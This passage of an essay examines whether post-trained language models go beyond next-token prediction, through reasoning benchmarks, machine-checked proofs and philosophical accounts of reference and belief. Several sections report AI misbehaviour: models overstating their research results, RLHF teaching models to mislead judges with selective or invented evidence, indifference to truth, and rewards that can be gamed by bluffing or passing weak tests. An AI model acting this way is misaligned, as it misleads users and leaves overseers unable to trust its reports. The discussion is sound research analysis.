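Before these results, the best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason came from puzzles with simple rules and very long solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used such puzzles to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

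The reasoning models did better than the models without extended thinking on puzzles of medium difficulty, but worse on easy ones. Both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles, however much computation they used.

Critics replied that some of those failures came from the test. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original experiments included starting positions with no solution. With a boat for two, for example, three pairs can get across but four can't, so marking a model wrong on the four-pair puzzle doesn't measure its reasoning.

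Other critics objected that long solutions can exceed a model's output limit. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks about 82,000. A limit of 64,000 tokens would make a model fail at 13 disks even if its method were correct.

As described earlier, small errors compound, which would make the score collapse even sooner, without any sudden loss of understanding. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without an error, and less than a 2% chance of completing the 4,095 moves for 12.

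Neither objection fully refutes the paper. The models used fewer tokens once puzzles became too hard for them, which is odd if they were only reaching their output limit, though a model might also stop early on a solution that it can't finish. The comparison at medium difficulty also still suggests that training for reasoning extended the range of puzzles that models could finish. Asking for a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks would be a better test of whether a model knows the method.

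### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Current models can fail on questions much simpler than these. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. The best five of 18 models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, those five averaged only 86%.

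A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with 92.4%, solved almost every question either every time or never.

A model that lacks a skill should fail several questions in the same group. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one version of the question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave 11 wrong answers to the other three versions combined.

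The large effect of small changes is some evidence against a fully general grasp of the skill. But 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with familiar text. Only 8% came from giving the usual answer to a well-known puzzle despite a changed detail, or from accepting a false premise. These errors are the closest recent counterpart to the effects in *Embers of Autoregression*.

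More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon got 55.1% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions entirely right at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort. On visual questions, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model can correct a calculation error by writing out its steps, but this can't recover a detail it misread in the picture.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group, but nobody tested whether they would be right sixteen times in a row.

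### Proofs that no text contained

A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI described it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

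*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several other cases from the same year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof uses algebraic number theory to solve a problem in geometry, so it is also a case of integration. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

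A problem listed as open may have appeared elsewhere. Erdős Problem 397, which an AI system solved in January, turned out to have been in the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Famous conjectures are safer tests because mathematicians would have noticed an existing solution. Using unpublished results is another safeguard. In February, 11 mathematicians set a test of ten lemmas from their current research. According to Liu, an OpenAI model solved about five, and assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. The mathematicians also fixed the list of problems in advance, whereas OpenAI's 372 groups of results in October came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

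These proofs rule out the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange existing text. Individual steps may well be familiar, as they are in human proofs, but the complete arguments were new, and Lean would have rejected text that merely resembled a proof. The proofs don't show how much post-training contributed. Pretraining supplied much of the mathematics, and reinforcement learning probably made long arguments more reliable, but search, tools and people also helped.

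A proof checker can let a model complete a proof that it would almost never write correctly in one attempt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model finds each one with a probability of 10%. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If a program checks every step and the model retries each one until it is correct, the model needs about 10,000 attempts at individual steps on average.

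Liu's examples show that a result can depend on the system around the model as well as on the model's training. GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups. GPT-5.5 proved it in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes proofs and another looks for errors. GPT-6 Astra didn't find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, even with guidance from an expert, but found one in 20 hours inside a larger system called Pharos. Liu worked on these systems and selected the examples, so they don't show how often such setups help.

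Human guidance mattered for the Riemann hypothesis too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to give the base model the same checker, computing budget and human help. It would probably do much worse, if only because base models are bad at following instructions and using tools, so a fair comparison would also need one fine-tuned just enough to work within the system.

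### Where checking is slow or impossible

Models have been much less successful at some open-ended work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

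In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. An obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning trains models on answers a program can check, and nobody has a program that grades the importance of a research question. This explanation would also predict the result of the transfer experiments described earlier, in which performance on logic puzzles improved little unless the model practised them.

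Epoch AI's task had a measurable result, since researchers can train a model with the new method and see how much it improves. But each measurement takes time and money, and a poor score doesn't show which idea to try next. By contrast, Lean quickly checks every step of a proof. The frequency and cost of checking may therefore matter more than whether a check exists.

Figures from OpenAI's own research also fit poorly with a simple division between checkable and open-ended work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A program can usually test code more easily than a judgement about a training run. The tasks surely differed in other ways, including difficulty, but the result is a reason not to attribute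 every gap to the reward.

Liu gives other reasons why research is harder than competition mathematics. A research problem may have no solution, a method that worked on one problem often doesn't work on the next, and one wrong lemma can invalidate everything built on it. Published papers also leave out most failed attempts, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on them provides many examples of how researchers choose what to try.

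A checker could help by providing rewards during training or by catching mistakes during use. There is evidence for both in mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI model solved five of six problems with proofs in ordinary language, which former medallists graded, so it didn't need a formal checker to write them. But when Liu and colleagues ran an error-finding system on 11 of OpenAI's later preprints, in each one it found mistakes that the company's model had missed. Researchers could test which matters more by taking the checker away. Performance on checkable problems should hold up if the advantage comes mainly from training, but fall towards the level seen on open-ended problems if it comes mainly from catching mistakes during use.

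## Beliefs, reference and goals

A proof checker can show that a model's proof about prime numbers is correct, but not whether anything inside the model is about prime numbers. A pocket calculator also gives correct answers, and few people would say it has beliefs about arithmetic. The last of the five senses of "beyond" was that a post-trained model aims at truth or success instead of likely text. Some philosophers have made this more precise as a claim about what a model's internal states are for, and they argue that human feedback can change that purpose.

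### An octopus on a telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) make a well-known case against meaning in text-trained systems in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn how expressions relate to the world.

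To illustrate this, they imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

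Current models often give plausible replies to such requests, so the story is now a poor guide to what text-trained systems can write. This doesn't refute the argument about meaning, because even if the octopus's replies always satisfied the islander, we could still ask what makes its words refer to anything.

Bender and Koller's argument has a narrower target than people often assume, because they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. That excludes models trained with RLHF or RLVR. Another of their examples suggests what the extra training could add. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function it computes, which the code alone doesn't display. RLVR on programming problems supplies some of what is missing, because a program runs the model's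 code on test inputs and the reward depends on the outputs. Human ratings supply less for ordinary language, because they indicate only whether a reply suited what somebody wanted.

### Shanahan's pot of water

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, advised people to remember the prediction objective when they describe language models. In his original paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he wrote that a "bare-bones" model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Many readers took him to mean that chatbots are mere predictors.

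Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. He says he was writing about how we use words, and that it isn't always appropriate to say a chatbot "believes" something where we would say so of a person. He also wishes he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'", where a stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data.

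Shanahan holds that "belief", in its natural use, applies to creatures that find things out and adjust what they do and say. A person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He describes a hierarchy that runs from the bare model up through chatbots, models that process images, models that use tools, and robots. The word "belief" needs fewer qualifications at each step.

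This hierarchy has no separate level for post-trained models. A base model and its RLHF version would both count as simple chatbots if they ran in the same chat program. But post-training can teach a model to use the tools that move a system up the hierarchy. A coding agent does something like looking in the pot when it runs a program, gets an error message and corrects what it wrote about the code.

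### Theories that need no feedback

Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the debate in *The Philosophy of Language Models* and call one common mistake the "redescription fallacy". People commit it when they reason that because pretraining minimises prediction error, a model only predicts tokens. This ignores later training and confuses an objective with a mechanism. Avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that feedback adds meaning, though, because on some theories a base model's words may already have meaning.

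One such theory, which draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, holds that a name refers to a person through a chain of uses that leads back to whoever first gave the name. Speakers can therefore refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A model might inherit such links from the people who wrote its training text. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. Some argue that a model's design can take the place of this intention, while others argue that mechanical repetition is enough.

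On another theory, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a network of other concepts, so "perpetual motion machine" can be meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles, so pretraining might teach them, although it's unclear whether learning statistical patterns amounts to grasping a role. RLHF doesn't take a model across an important boundary on either theory. RLHF matters much more if meaning or belief depends on what an internal state is supposed to do.

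### Selection for tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside text, independently of anyone's interpretation. They later revised the paper and separated the case for post-training from the case for pretraining. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), appeared in February 2026. Their argument from post-training runs as follows:

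1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training favoured it for doing so.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
3. Training favours internal states that help the model succeed.
4. When feedback rewards factual accuracy, success depends on how the world is, so training favours states for carrying information about the world.
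5. Some states of a model trained this way therefore refer to the world, and so do the outputs they help to produce.

The first premise requires representations, which must be capable of error. Carrying information isn't enough, since smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. A history of selection explains how error is possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped animals in the past. When an optical illusion activates these neurons and there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

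The second premise relies on indirect links, but most people's link to enriched uranium is indirect too. They have only heard or read about it, and their words still refer to it.

For the fourth premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank replies only by truthfulness. Training on these rankings makes the more truthful replies more likely, and states in the model that track the relevant facts acquire the function of tracking them. They can have this function even if the model still gets facts wrong, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

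They also argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT's board representation developed because it helped predict legal moves, so tracking the board became the representation's function. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text follows looser rules than a board game.

One of their thought experiments shows how unusual this sense of "beyond" is. Suppose one model is pretrained and post-trained, while another is only pretrained but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. The two would assign the same probabilities to every text. Yet on this account, the second model's states can refer only to what pretraining alone allows. Post-training could therefore take a model beyond prediction in this sense without any difference that pass@k, a probe or a steering vector could detect.

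For the same reason, the account can't explain why post-trained models perform better, and it isn't meant to. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that a "relatively marginal procedure" was unlikely to determine whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, because many simple organisms have states with meaning.

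Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly don't claim that models understand language, know anything or have minds. Neurons that detect edges don't understand edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether models could be just as successful without it. The two identical models suggest that they could. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument in a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, a reader raised the related problem that engineers also tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide them successfully. If the account implies that such a controller has states that refer to temperature or pressure, reference requires very little.

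Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory only adds another description of grounding, and that a description of grounding isn't grounding. This is true but doesn't count against the theory, because we judge a theory by whether it explains its subject correctly. A theory of digestion, for example, only has to explain what stomachs do.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument may not cover many of a model's states. Suppose pretraining produces a state that tracks capital cities, and none of the later feedback concerns geography. The state may survive post-training only because nothing disturbed it. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains where the feedback emphasised accuracy. But the experiments on internal changes found that post-training often reuses what pretraining built, so it may be hard to show that feedback favoured a state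 because it tracks the world. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on feedback that rewards accuracy and one on feedback that ignores it. If the state deteriorated only in the second copy, that would be evidence that rewarding accuracy had preserved it.

### Truth as the standard for belief

A state can refer to something without being a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents a restaurant but makes no mistake if the scene is false. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build their argument on this difference:

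1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard for a model's internal states comes from what those states are supposed to achieve.
3. In pretraining, they are supposed to help the model match its training text, whether or not the text is true.
4. Fine-tuning can reward truthfulness, which gives the states a further aim.
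5. The states of a suitably fine-tuned model can therefore be beliefs, while those of a merely pretrained model generally can't.

The third premise applies even to a model with an internal picture of the world. If a false but simple picture helps the model predict text better, the picture serves its purpose. By this standard, there would be nothing wrong with the network described earlier that predicted orbits from a nonsensical law of force.

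Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's states represent the world, which is roughly what Coelho Mollo and Millière try to establish. They claim only that fine-tuned models "might well" have beliefs, not that any particular chatbot does, and they leave open exactly how a state comes to have truth as its standard.

They also describe routes to belief that don't involve feedback. A developer could train a model on text chosen because it is true, or connect it to a camera. A model trained on true text could go beyond prediction in this sense even if next-token prediction were its only training. The two papers differ on the second route. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained to match pictures with captions has states whose only clear function is matching, so adding images isn't enough.

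If truth does become the standard, contradictions become faults, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. In a pretrained model, contradictions are part of fitting the data well, since the internet contradicts itself.

To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it whether a statement p is the case and calculating

credence in p = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

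Assent includes "yes", "sure" and similar replies. If a model assents with probability 0.3, dissents with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This formula measures only the belief a model reveals, so it fails if the model lies. The limitation is serious after RLHF because, if raters prefer agreeable answers, training can raise the probability of "yes" without changing anything that tracks the facts.

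Millière and Buckner make clear that philosophers haven't settled whether models have beliefs. Some accept that models have representations but doubt that these amount to stable beliefs, because a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt. Others think we are justified in attributing beliefs to a system if that is the best way to explain its behaviour. On that view, post-training matters because it makes a model answer as roughly the same character each time.

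Looking inside the model hasn't resolved the dispute. Millière and Buckner describe probes that were trained to distinguish true statements from false ones but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned a surface feature that correlated with truth in the training examples.

### What approval selects for

Both arguments depend on feedback that rewards truth, but raters can only reward what they believe is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for further work.

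Theories of representation have long faced a similar problem. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with an internal state usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. To explain why the state represents flies and not "flies or bees", philosophers appeal to its function. If the state survived because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies. In RLHF, approval plays the role that food plays for the frog. A false answer that raters approve of affects training in the same way as a true one, so the history of selection seems to favour states that track what raters will accept.

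How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one true reply and one false one. They always choose the reply that looks better, which is the true one in 900 pairs and the false one in the other 100. A model that always prefers the true reply agrees with them 900 times, but a model that prefers whichever reply looks better agrees every time, so training favours the second model. If the raters had instead made 100 mistakes at random, because they were tired, nothing about the replies would predict the mistakes, and preferring the true reply would be the best policy available.

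*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues mentioned earlier, found evidence of patterned mistakes in question answering and programming. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the answers were no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and about 18 on programming problems. Some wrong answers included selective or invented evidence. More time would probably have exposed many of these errors, but that supports the objection, because training had favoured errors that people were likely to miss under the conditions in which they judged.

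*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), studies indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. Liang and colleagues measure the difference with an index:

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether the model asserts it. Suppose a sales assistant estimates the probabilities that four cameras are waterproof as 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, the index is 0.01. If it says only the last two are, the index is also 0.01, because its claims still depend on its estimates, though in reverse. If it says only the first and last are, the index is 1.

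Liang and colleagues found that RLHF made models more indifferent to truth by this measure. Asking models to reason before answering also increased some kinds of bullshit, including empty rhetoric and statements that are technically true but misleading. The index compares a model's claims with its own estimates, so it can rise while the estimates remain accurate. In that case, the states that track the facts would still exist but have less influence on what the model writes. This is a problem for both arguments, which need those states to guide the model's output.

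The results are consistent with human feedback sometimes rewarding truth. Raters who have sources, expertise and enough time can catch many false answers, and in subjects where they do, the premise about feedback is reasonable. Hofweber and colleagues point out that human perception raises a similar difficulty, because it may connect us only to how things appear. But someone who misjudges the height of a step soon trips over it, whereas a rater who approves a false answer may never find out.

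### Where a checker helps

Confident wording doesn't impress a program that compares a number with a reference answer. RLVR therefore avoids the problem of persuasion wherever a program decides the reward, though each kind of check leaves some other gap:

| Task | What determines the reward | How a faulty response can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
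| Competition mathematics | A reference answer | Wrong reasoning reaches the right number |
| Programming | Tests that run the code | The tests miss a fault |
| Factual questions | A recorded answer | The record is wrong or out of date |
| Laboratory predictions | A measurement | The prediction is right by luck |
| History, legal argument, personal advice | A human or model judge | The response only looks right |

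The gaps are larger in some fields than in others. A correct proof checker accepts no invalid proof, so any mistake must be in the statement being proved. In history or personal advice, the only checks available often depend on somebody's opinion, and replacing the human judge with a language model doesn't remove the problem.

Mathematics has the clearest standard of truth, and the argument about belief applies to it easily, since beliefs about numbers can be true or false like any others. The argument about reference fits it awkwardly. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a causal link, however indirect, between a state and what it represents, and numbers don't cause anything. They may be willing to interpret this condition loosely, since they treat an Othello position as something outside language. Programming fits the argument about reference more easily, because running code is a physical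 event whose results can differ from what its author expected.

Rewarding correct answers also differs from rewarding honesty. The usual scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This encourages bluffing, because a model does best by always guessing, even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. Developers can use checkable rewards to discourage bluffing by subtracting c points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

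A standard learned in one situation does not automatically apply in others. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on hints, training that rewarded correct answers usually made models more easily swayed by a user's suggestion.

### Text, experience and goals

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that learning from people's text is the wrong starting point. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says, "All learning is continual. We always act and we learn." He and Khurram Javed, who was interviewed with him, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

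Pretraining isn't experience in his sense, because a model's predictions don't affect the text that follows. RLVR is closer, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. A coding agent may take dozens of actions and see the result of each one before it receives a reward.

But this is a limited form of experience. People usually choose the problems, each attempt soon ends, and the developer eventually stops the training. If a deployed agent opens a file and finds it was wrong about the contents, it can correct itself for the rest of that conversation. Its weights stay the same, so it starts the next conversation with the same mistaken expectation unless a note was saved. The agent has found something out by Shanahan's standard, but it hasn't learned by Sutton's.

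Some robots come closer to meeting both standards. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train jointly on images, language and records of movement. Training favours some of their internal states because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings as intended. This links those states to the world more directly than a rater's opinion of a sentence does, though such a robot may also stop learning when its training ends.

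Whether any of this gives a model goals depends on how strictly we define a goal. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify, particularly those fine-tuned on human preferences. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and develop them through learning into a coherent set, but designers specify the goals of most current agents.

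Even a goal in the weaker sense is hard to infer from a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high scores, which might be an aim to be correct, an aim to satisfy the checker or a habit that usually produces correct answers. On ordinary training problems, all three lead to the same response. Researchers could separate the first two by showing a model the checker's reference answer to a problem and telling it that this answer is wrong. A model that aims to be correct should still give the correct answer, while a model that aims to satisfy the checker should give the reference answer. A model with only a habit would probably also give the correct answer, so researchers would need a problem where the usual method fails to distinguish it from a model that aims to be correct.
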